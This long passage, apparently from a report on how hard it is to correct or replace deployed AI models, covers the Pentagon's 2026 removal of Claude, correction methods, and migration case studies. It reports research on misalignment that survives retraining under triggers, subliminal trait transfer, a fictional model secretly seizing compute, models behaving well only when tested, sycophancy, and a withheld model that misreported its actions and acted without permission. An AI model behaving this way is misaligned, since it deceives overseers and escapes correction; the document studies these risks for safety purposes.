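Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). After negotiations failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported the request in a brief, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon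 fight* (2026).

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February. Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had already quoted an official saying that the department would need "an orderly replacement" if it cut ties.

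The military was using Claude in the war with Iran at the time. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to avoid depriving troops of important tools during major combat. So both sides accepted keeping Claude in service for some months, even though the Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

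Officials and news reports described the department's progress as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 18 | More than a month needed to begin moving operations in Iran to another model |
| 15 June | 108 | At least two-thirds of AI workflows moved |
| 27 August | 181 | Six months since the order |
| 10 September | 195 | About 90 per cent moved, including all work on Maven |
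| 5 October | 220 | Use of Claude reported to have ended |

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) attributes the March estimate to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Fortune (2026) reports the June figure from a department post on X, and Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports Michael's figure for September.

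The final entry is based on a BBC report. *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026), an article in the Portuguese newspaper Observador, cites the BBC as reporting that the department had completely stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article that also relies on the BBC, adds that the department had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because Claude was in several systems. It puts the delay at about two months, but 5 October was only five weeks after the end of August.

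These figures are rough. The department supplied the percentages and had an interest in showing that it could manage without Anthropic. It also did not define "workflow", so the June and September figures may count different things. Taken at face value, the first two-thirds of the work took 108 days and the rest took 112. The difficult cases at the end seem to have caused the delay. Maven had looked like the hardest case, but Michael said in September that its transition had finished "months ago", so it was not one of them.

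### How users resisted

Many people who worked with Claude did not want to lose it. Sources in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times considered it better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another objection was that the department's IT staff had only just got military users comfortable with AI.

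Some staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit fully to another model or make it easy to return to Claude. These people were behaving reasonably if they expected the order to be reversed. A removal may take longer when the people carrying it out doubt that it is final.

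The ChatGPT users who protested over GPT-4o could complain in public and threaten to cancel their subscriptions, but the Pentagon staff who resisted Claude's removal were under orders. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". The staff slowed the removal but could not make the department abandon it.

People who have used a model for months learn which of its answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The triage nurses, who have learned to allow for low chest-pain scores, would have the same problem if their model were replaced. The Pentagon's progress figures count migrated systems and don't show whether such mistakes increased.

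### Why recertification did not take 18 months

A replacement for Claude needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Yet the department replaced Claude in a little over seven months.

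Part of the explanation may be that Saunders was describing the approval of a whole new system. Often the department needed only to put another model into software that it had already approved. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models themselves was simple. According to the magazine itself, the hardest part would be rewiring what people had built around Claude. If a certificate covers the surrounding software separately from the model, changing the model may require much less testing.

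The department had also started looking for other suppliers before the order. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and xAI received access too. A hospital that started looking for a replacement only after its provider announced a retirement would not have that head start.

The Pentagon had another advantage over a hospital because it approves its own systems. The leaders who wanted Claude removed could give the reviews of its replacements more staff and a higher priority, or accept more risk, whereas a hospital can't make a medical regulator hurry. The case shows that an 18-month estimate can shrink when the organisation that grants approvals wants the change, but it gives little idea of how long the process takes when the regulator is independent.

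Some work probably moved without any new certification. Reuters' sources said staff had begun to use Microsoft Excel instead of Claude for some searches of large datasets. If a task went back to manual work or ended, the department would stop needing Claude for it without having replaced the model. Michael's figure of 90 per cent doesn't show how often this happened.

### Other models in the same role

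By September the military was using models from several companies in place of Claude. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. This conflicts with what users had told Reuters in March. The models had changed since then, but Michael had also led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. On 31 August the department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal for staff, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

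Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, however good the supplier. With several models in service, the department should find it easier to remove any one of them. But its reliance on AI as a whole may be growing, which would entrench AI's role even though the department replaced the weights. One official told Vincent that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office.

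The early use of Excel suggests that people could still do some of the work without AI, at least while they remembered how, though Reuters' sources described this as wasteful. Claude had been on classified networks for less than two years, so most staff had spent longer doing their jobs without it than with it. After ten years of use, returning to the old methods might be much harder.

### How the case bears on a faulty model

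The Pentagon case counts against the strongest fear about ossification, that an entangled model can't be removed. Claude had been the only model of its kind on classified networks, and the military was using it in a war. The department still removed it, despite the need for recertification and resistance from staff who preferred it.

The cause of the removal limits the comparison, however. The department objected to Anthropic's terms of use and didn't claim that Claude was already giving dangerous answers, so it could keep the model running while it prepared alternatives. If it had found that Claude was distorting intelligence reports, it might have switched the model off much sooner and accepted the disruption. Or it might have hesitated longer, because a suspected fault is harder to prove than a disagreement over a contract, and there would have been no public ultimatum to enforce.

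The Pentagon removed Claude while Anthropic wanted to keep supplying it. With a misaligned model, the provider might instead need to withdraw it over its customers' objections. In that situation, Anthropic could not have ordered Pentagon staff to adopt another company's model, as Hegseth could, and it would have had to weigh their objections against a fault it might not fully understand.

Replacing Claude with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini solved the department's problem because the companies behind those models offered acceptable terms. If all four models had shared a fault, the department would have had to do without such models until someone corrected one of them. The transition does not show how well the department would have coped with that, because other models were available to take over the work.

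## Correcting misaligned behaviour in a model that others depend on

A provider whose model is misleading people or giving patients the wrong priority has less time than the Pentagon had, because the model does more harm each week it stays in service. The provider has to weigh corrections that work quickly against those that fix the cause.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the methods that computer-security teams use when something goes wrong. It separates containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which repairs the cause. A provider often needs both, because a repair takes time.

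### The available corrections

The table lists six corrections, roughly from the least to the most disruptive. The times are estimates.

| Correction | Time to take effect | What it disrupts | Effect on the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Hours | Usually little | Covers it |
| Output filter | Days or weeks | Good answers blocked by mistake | Covers it |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Anything fitted to the old behaviour | May remove it |
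| Rollback | About a day | Anything fitted to the update | Removes it if the update caused it |
| Restricted access | Minutes or hours | Excluded users and features | Leaves it in place for everyone else |
| Retirement | Minutes in an emergency, months with notice | Every application that uses the model | Removes it unless the successor shares it |

None of these corrections reaches copies of an open-weight model that other people already run.

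### Instructions and filters

A provider can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but the weights stay the same, so the model keeps the tendency and may still show it when a user's request encourages it. Adding instructions can also weaken the effect of existing ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o followed instructions less reliably when a prompt contained many of them. And a change to ChatGPT's system prompt doesn't affect companies that use the API, since they write their own prompts. The triage model's provider could only advise the assistant's developers to change their prompt.

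An output filter is a program, often another model, that checks each answer before it reaches the user. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filters for outputs such as malicious code or the genetic sequences of viruses, which a program may be able to recognise from the output alone. But a filter can't tell from a triage score alone that a patient given a 3 needed a 2. It would have to assess the patient again, and if it did this better than the model, the hospitals should use the filter's score instead.

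Filters also block good answers. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is faulty, and a filter blocks 80 per cent of the faulty answers and 0.1 per cent of the others. Out of a million answers, it would block 80 of the 100 faulty ones and about 1,000 good ones. A person can rephrase a blocked question, but a program that needs a number from 1 to 5 may fail.

### Why retraining may only hide a fault

Retraining changes the weights, so it can address the cause of misaligned behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues expect it to be slow because developers have to experiment and then check that the repair has not created new problems. They also note that one common method, which rewards answers that people prefer, steers a model away from using a dangerous ability without removing it.

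Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether retraining repairs a model that has learned to misbehave. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. Earlier research had found that this narrow training also makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. The team then trained the model on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, as a developer might do to repair it. Finally, they asked it eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each.

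After the full 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a system prompt told it to answer inside a Python code template, which resembled the bad training examples, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41 per cent. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers.

The difference was much larger when the team mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in less than 0.4 per cent of ordinary cases and in 22.3 per cent of cases with the Python template. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored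 on a fishing trip were misaligned.

A retrained triage model might therefore pass every standard test and still make the old mistake with notes written in a certain style. The experiments were small and used deliberately harmful data, so they don't show how often this happens in commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues still think such training can be worthwhile, because it also made misaligned answers rarer when the trigger was present.

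### The rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o in 2025 shows how fast a provider can act. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

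OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Sculley and colleagues described this kind of entanglement in 2015.

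Testing before the release had not prevented the problem. The standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression and released the update anyway. It now says it will block a release over such behaviour even when the metrics are good.

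Several things made this fault easy to correct. The update was only a few days old, so few people or programs could have adapted to it. OpenAI still had the previous version, which users already knew. The fault was also obvious enough for the company to notice over a weekend. If the model had been subtly misleading people, OpenAI might have found out months later, when many more applications relied on the new version.

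The rollback could not remove any sycophancy GPT-4o already had before the update. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. The restored version also began the line of GPT-4o models that users later fought to keep.

### Restricted access and shutdown

A provider can reduce a model's opportunities to do harm without changing the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues list options that include blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, banning high-stakes uses, and stopping the model from browsing the web or running other programs. If an AI agent takes actions without permission, removing its tools may prevent most of the harm while leaving it able to answer questions.

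The provider can also cut off everyone except a list of essential customers, such as emergency services. This works well against malicious users, since a hospital is unlikely to be one, but badly when the model is at fault, because the customers who would be harmed most by wrong answers may receive them for longest. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional scenarios, a model secretly takes over other customers' requests to gain computing power for its own task. An automatic limit cuts off ordinary customers when too many answers turn out to be irrelevant. Essential customers keep their access, and about 15 per cent of their requests still get irrelevant answers until staff shut the model down a few hours later.

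Retiring a model removes the fault, but also everything useful the model did. Applications that call the retired model through the API usually fail, but a provider can make the change smoother in its own products. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it automatically moved customised assistants to the closest GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 model.

### The goblins in GPT-5

In 2026, OpenAI masked a harmless fault in one model while repairing it for later ones. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 but did not find it alarming. It investigated again when GPT-5.4 produced even more of these references.

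Most of the mentions of goblins came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions. It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for playful language, and in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, this reward favoured answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

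The habit then spread to conversations that did not use the personality. OpenAI thinks one reason was that it used the models' own answers as training data. If a model's rewarded answers mention goblins and developers train the model on them, it becomes more likely to mention goblins in later answers.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. By then OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its programming agent, OpenAI suppressed the habit with an instruction. It also published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back, which implies that the habit remains in the weights.

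OpenAI applied the patch and also corrected the training process for future models. But nobody's work depended on the references to goblins, and the company could measure the problem by counting a few words. A tendency to hide uncertainty would be much harder to measure, and customers might like the confident answers it produced.

### Why a patch might replace a repair

Ossification is a concern partly because faults can surface after a model is released. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Some faults appear only when a model interacts with other systems, and some harms take a long time to develop. People also find ways to make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to new tools. A deceptive model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until it is released.

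While a fault goes unnoticed, more comes to depend on the model, so the provider risks more by correcting it suddenly. Any customers it loses may go to its competitors. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a contract guaranteeing a minimum level of service could even pressure a company to restore a dangerous model too soon.

Patching a model with a filter avoids most of the disruption that repairing the model itself would cause. Once the filter has stopped the most visible incidents, the remaining harm may no longer seem to justify breaking thousands of applications. If the provider then puts off the repair, more applications come to depend on the model, and a later repair becomes more disruptive.

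Companies have withdrawn faulty models quickly. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it posted offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many others to depend on it. They expect companies to hesitate more when a model has become part of many other products.

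The six properties that make a system hard to switch off, according to Sourbut in *Can't we just unplug it?*, are:

- speed, if a system gains power before people can react
- imperceptibility, if people don't notice its power or its harmful effects
- robustness, if it has no single point of failure
- dependence, if removing it would damage other things that people value
- defence, if it can resist or deter attempts to remove it
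- expansion, if it can copy itself or grow

The properties come in degrees, and a large amount of one may be enough on its own. The argument about late faults combines two of them, dependence and imperceptibility. If people notice on a model's first day that it is dangerous, they can remove it before anyone relies on it, but if nobody notices a fault for a year, dependence has that year to grow.

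Sourbut also asks who the "we" in "unplug it" would be. People who would lose from a model's removal know what they are losing, while the benefit may be a lower chance of harm to strangers. The more uncertain the danger, the harder it is for these groups to agree. Sourbut expected emotional dependence to matter as much as economic dependence, and the campaign to keep GPT-4o at least partly supports this. Sourbut proposes avoiding dependence on unproven systems and planning how to reduce the damage if one has to be removed.

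### How delay adds to the harm

A toy model gives a sense of how much the choice of correction matters. Suppose a fault causes a constant number of incidents, all equally serious, until the provider withdraws the model:

total harm = incidents per day × days until withdrawal.

Suppose a fault in the model causes 10 incidents a day, and the provider takes 35 days to detect it and decide what to do. The provider can then restore an earlier version in one day or retire the model after a notice period. If it retires the model, it can also add a filter that stops 80 per cent of the incidents during the notice period, leaving two a day.

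| Correction | Calculation | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| One-day rollback | 10 × 36 | 360 |
| 60 days' notice | 10 × 95 | 950 |
| 60 days' notice with a filter | 10 × 35 + 2 × 60 | 470 |
| A year's notice | 10 × 400 | 4,000 |
| A year's notice with a filter | 10 × 35 + 2 × 365 | 1,080 |

If the provider rolls the model back, 350 of the 360 incidents happen before it decides to act, so faster detection is almost the only way to reduce the harm further. If it gives 60 days' notice with no filter in place, nearly two thirds of the incidents happen after the decision.

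The filter halves the harm if the retirement date stays the same. But if the filter makes the problem seem less urgent and the provider postpones retirement, the benefit shrinks. After 300 days of notice, the filtered model has caused 350 + 600 = 950 incidents, as many as an unfiltered model with 60 days' notice. With any further delay, the filtered model causes more incidents than an unfiltered model retired on the earlier date.

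The table leaves out the harm that a withdrawal itself causes. An immediate rollback prevents 590 incidents that would occur with 60 days' notice. If the sudden change would cause more than 590 additional incidents of the same severity, for instance because hospitals had no other way to sort patients, the provider should give notice. The numbers are invented, but a real provider would have to make this kind of comparison, and it would probably know how many customers it had much more accurately than how many people the fault had harmed.

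### Fast turnover and hasty updates

The best evidence against this fear is that commercial models are in service only briefly. Providers have kept retiring them although many applications were not ready, as Kim found. Routine retirement also limits the harm from a fault that nobody detects. A model with 10 incidents a day would have about 4,300 in 14 months, the median lifespan of the retired Claude models.

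That is more than in the example with a year's notice, so turnover is a slow safeguard. But it does set a limit, and it works even if nobody finds the fault, proves it or persuades customers that it matters.

Providers also control the models they host. OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for all of ChatGPT's users within about a day of deciding to, and its retirement policy allows shorter notice for safety reasons. But providers do not appear to have used this control to urgently correct an older model, which makes it harder to rely on. The GPT-4o update was only a few days old, and users had months of notice before scheduled retirements. Neither situation resembles discovering a dangerous fault in a model that hospitals and banks have used for a year.

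Another objection is that quick changes can do more harm than the faults they correct. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A provider of hosted AI could recover more easily by restoring the old model on its own computers, but it could not undo what its customers' software had done in the meantime.

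Automated systems can cause great damage before anyone reacts. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. For such cases they recommend limits that trigger automatically, like the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges.

These cases are a reason to test an urgent correction before releasing it to everyone, but a weaker reason to leave a known fault alone. OpenAI's sycophantic update was a routine improvement, and the fastest changes that followed, the new system prompt and the rollback, reduced the harm. Restoring a previously deployed version is also less risky than rushing out a new one.

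A successor may also turn out worse than the model it was meant to replace. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the reasons reported by the Wall Street Journal, which were that the model was not always honest about what it had done, and that it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

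The company found these faults before the release and delayed it, as it had promised to do after the sycophancy episode. But if it had needed GPT-6.1 Astra to replace a dangerous model, it would have had to keep the dangerous model running, restore an older one or leave its customers without a model.

### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Replacing a model quickly protects people only if the new model lacks the old one's fault. The goblins persisted through several changes of weights, and GPT-5.5 had more of them than its predecessor. Developers often use one model's answers to train another, so they may pass on faults that nobody has noticed.

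An experiment by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggested that this can happen even when the training data has no visible connection to the fault. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. After this training, the student was more likely to say cats when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning and found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small open-weight Qwen model.

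If a dangerous tendency could spread in the same way, a developer could read every training example and find nothing wrong. Nief and colleagues therefore tested how robust the effect is, mainly with a Qwen model and a small Google model. They varied the size of the adapter, the small set of extra weights trained in the original experiment on the open-weight model. The effect was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes, though the exact size depended on the animal. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

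How often the Qwen model named the wolf also depended on the system prompt. Before training, it named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in up to 50.4 per cent of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training. With no system prompt, the same trained model named the wolf in only 12.9 per cent of answers.

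Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way for a trait to spread. This is reassuring for a developer that trains a successor by adjusting all its weights, but less so for companies that fine-tune models with adapters. Because the effect depends on context, a test with the wrong system prompt could also miss an inherited trait. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the result for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 has the same explanation.

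Faults can also spread through data that looks ordinary, or even through data in which they are visible. The student models in Tang and Yen's experiment picked up a teacher's attitude to risk from correct answers to science questions. The goblins were visible in GPT-5.5's training data, but OpenAI did not know to look for them until training had begun.

A fault may even spread to other companies' models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so the character entered the text that developers use to train new models. A few lines of prompting could make later models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, behave similarly. Language models can imitate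 many characters, so this does not prove that the Bing conversations were the cause. If they were, retiring the original chatbot could not have removed the behaviour from later models, because the conversations were already public.

When several models share a fault, changing supplier doesn't help either. The developers have to find the cause in the data or the rewards, as OpenAI did with the goblins, and then train a model without it.

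### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies gradually, without a sudden takeover or AI systems conspiring to seize power. Correcting individual models would not remove this larger danger.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even some autocracies a reason to educate their citizens. If AI does this work instead, institutions have less need to keep people prosperous or content, and people have less power to object.

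Competition makes it hard for companies to avoid handing decisions to AI, because one that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, so human skill can decline before the AI is ready. As people lose influence in one area, they become less able to resist losing it in others. For example, companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence politicians and public opinion.

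This would be a frozen role on the scale of a whole society. Each model might do what its owner wanted and have no fault that retraining could correct. Dependence on AI in general could grow even while individual models are constantly replaced, because the competition that pushes companies to adopt AI also pushes them to switch to better models.

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with history and economic reasoning but don't measure how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues also depends on AI replacing people in nearly every important role. If people were still needed in enough of those roles, they would keep some of their bargaining power.

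Misaligned behaviour can become hard to correct well before a model becomes impossible to replace. Even if a hospital replaced its triage model every year, once most of the nurses who had triaged unaided had left, few people in the department could tell whether the latest model's scores were wrong.

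## Ways to keep a deployed model replaceable

To stay in control of its triage assistant, a hospital has to be able to switch to another model and to sort patients for a while without one. It can prepare by testing possible successors and running drills in which staff work unaided.

### How Tursio moves its prompts

Tursio sells a search tool that turns questions in ordinary English into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (2025), by Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, describes how the company coped with two model retirements. Tursio had built the tool on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI deprecated with a year's notice. The company moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI soon deprecated with three months' notice, and then to GPT-4.1.

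GPT-4-32k passed all of Tursio's tests with the company's old prompts. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98 per cent and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3 per cent. Both newer models misread a column named TIMES_LATE as a time. GPT-4.1 often failed to sort results by date when a question asked about a trend "over time", because the prompts did not specify this. GPT-4.5-preview added messages that Tursio's parser could not read.

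The company now follows five steps:

1. Run a set of test questions on the new model and note the failures.
2. Rewrite the prompts for the tasks that failed.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide to decide what to change.
4. Run the questions again, and keep rewriting until they all pass.
5. Run the product's ordinary tests. If any fail, add questions to the set and start again.

The set contains 110 questions drawn from customers' real use, at three levels of difficulty. The hardest require the model to infer something, such as which column "over the last two months" refers to.

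GPT-4.1 passed every test with rewritten prompts. Some prompts had grown from a few lines to a page because they stated rules that GPT-4-32k had inferred. Tripathi and colleagues say their first migration took a couple of months and the new procedure reduces this to a couple of weeks. This is the company's own estimate, and some of the time saved may come from experience rather than the procedure.

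The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the staff rewrote the prompts until the tests passed. Even if GPT-4.1 had passed 110 new questions chosen at random, its true failure rate could have been as high as 2.7 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence).

### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger migration at the software company Verint. Its question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mainly for call-centre staff. The system answers from documents it receives with each question, and is supposed to say it doesn't know when the documents don't contain the answer. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement.

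Verint's procedure has six steps:

1. List the models that pass the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost.
2. Drop any that cannot reliably produce the required format.
3. Count how often each model says it doesn't know, and compare its accuracy with the old model's.
4. Drop any that decline to answer much more often, respond more slowly or are less accurate.
5. Check the style of the answers, adjust the prompt if necessary and test again.
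6. Choose one or more models that together cover every region and feature.

Accuracy is the hardest thing to compare, because people are too slow to grade every answer and automatic graders make mistakes. Three people graded a sample of 146 answers to measure how reliable several automatic graders were. The best automatic grader used a Claude model to check each answer against the documents. On Verint's own test questions, it accepted about 90 per cent of the right answers but also about 38 per cent of the wrong ones.

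Such a lenient grader hides differences between models. Suppose the old model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 800:

accepted from the old model = 700 × 0.90 + 300 × 0.38 = 744

accepted from the new model = 800 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.38 = 796

An improvement of 10 percentage points looks like an improvement of about 5. Casey and colleagues therefore included the grader's error rates, and their uncertainty about those rates, in the comparison. Their formula assumes that an ungraded answer is as likely to be wrong as right, but people had accepted about three quarters of the sample from Verint's own questions, so the differences they report are probably too small.

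The table shows some of the 11 candidates. HotpotQA is a public set of questions, and the brackets give 90 per cent intervals:

| Model | Change in accuracy, Verint's questions (points) | Change in accuracy, HotpotQA (points) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Too expensive, missing in some regions |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Main replacement |
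| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Used when customers send files |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | Dropped |

The team also tried five rewritten prompts on Nova 2 Lite, and none was clearly better than the one written for Claude 3 Haiku. Tursio's prompts had transferred less well, perhaps because they relied on the model to infer what users meant, whereas Verint's limited it to answering from the documents.

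In Verint's tests, the grader compared the new model's answers with the documents rather than with the old model's answers, so a model could pass while correcting its predecessor's mistakes. The hospitals' acceptance test would not have allowed this.

The tests were small and only in English, although the product supports several languages. Verint chose the main replacement for its price, speed and availability. It is also an open-weight model, so its developer could not recall it.

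### Warnings that reach the software

A migration procedure helps only if someone starts it in time. Kim found developers who learned of a retirement from an error message, and notes that a provider's emails may go to a contractor who set up the account. Kim suggests that providers add a warning to every response from a deprecated model. Developers could also install a check that looks up the retirement date of each model named in their code and blocks new releases as a date approaches.

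Kim expects that such a check would have prevented most of the late migrations in the study, but did not test this. Warnings alone may be less effective, since Kim cites earlier research in which Java programmers largely ignored warnings about outdated functions. A blocked release is harder to ignore, but it doesn't help with a product that nobody is developing any more.

### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

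Website operators have more experience with urgent replacement. A site proves its identity to browsers with a certificate, a file in which a trusted company confirms that an encryption key belongs to the site's domain name. The company can revoke the certificate before it expires. Certificate issuers and browser makers set the rules through the CA/Browser Forum, and for some faults the issuer must revoke the certificate within 24 hours.

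In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest certificate issuers, discovered that it had been checking some domains incorrectly. Customers could prove that they controlled a domain by adding a random value to its DNS records. In some cases the value had to start with an underscore so that it could never match a real domain name, but DigiCert had left the underscore out. DigiCert (2024) called the chance of a match practically negligible, but the rule made no exception for small risks.

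The mistake affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to heise's *DigiCert*. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's report to the browser maker Mozilla, gives the sequence of events:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the mistake |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It tells customers that it will revoke their certificates within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it |
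| 30 July, 19:01 | The court grants a temporary restraining order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to allow delays, but none beyond 3 August |
| 3 August, 20:47 | DigiCert has revoked all 83,267 certificates |

Some customers did not see the notice, and others mistook it for a phishing email. DigiCert said some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace all their certificates in time without interrupting services. The company mainly blamed a lack of automation, though some customers with automated systems also could not meet the deadline.

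The customer that went to court was Alegeus, which runs healthcare benefit accounts. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) summarises its arguments that millions of people would suffer, that a week's delay would do little harm, and that DigiCert had caused the problem. The order gave Alegeus up to seven days, and the two companies settled before the court reached a final decision.

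After DigiCert agreed to delay revoking certificates for customers in exceptional circumstances, many more customers claimed to qualify. Its staff could not review the claims fast enough, so on 1 August it delayed revocation for everyone who had not yet finished replacing their certificates. An AI provider would probably face the same problem if it had not decided in advance which customers could keep a faulty model a little longer.

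DigiCert had good reason to fear missing the deadline. About a month earlier, Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from another issuer, Entrust. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that many of Entrust's failures were late revocations. DigiCert still took five days to revoke the certificates. The delay was easier to defend because the missing underscore was almost harmless, so we can't tell from this case how customers or the court would have reacted to a serious danger.

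### Shorter lifetimes for certificates

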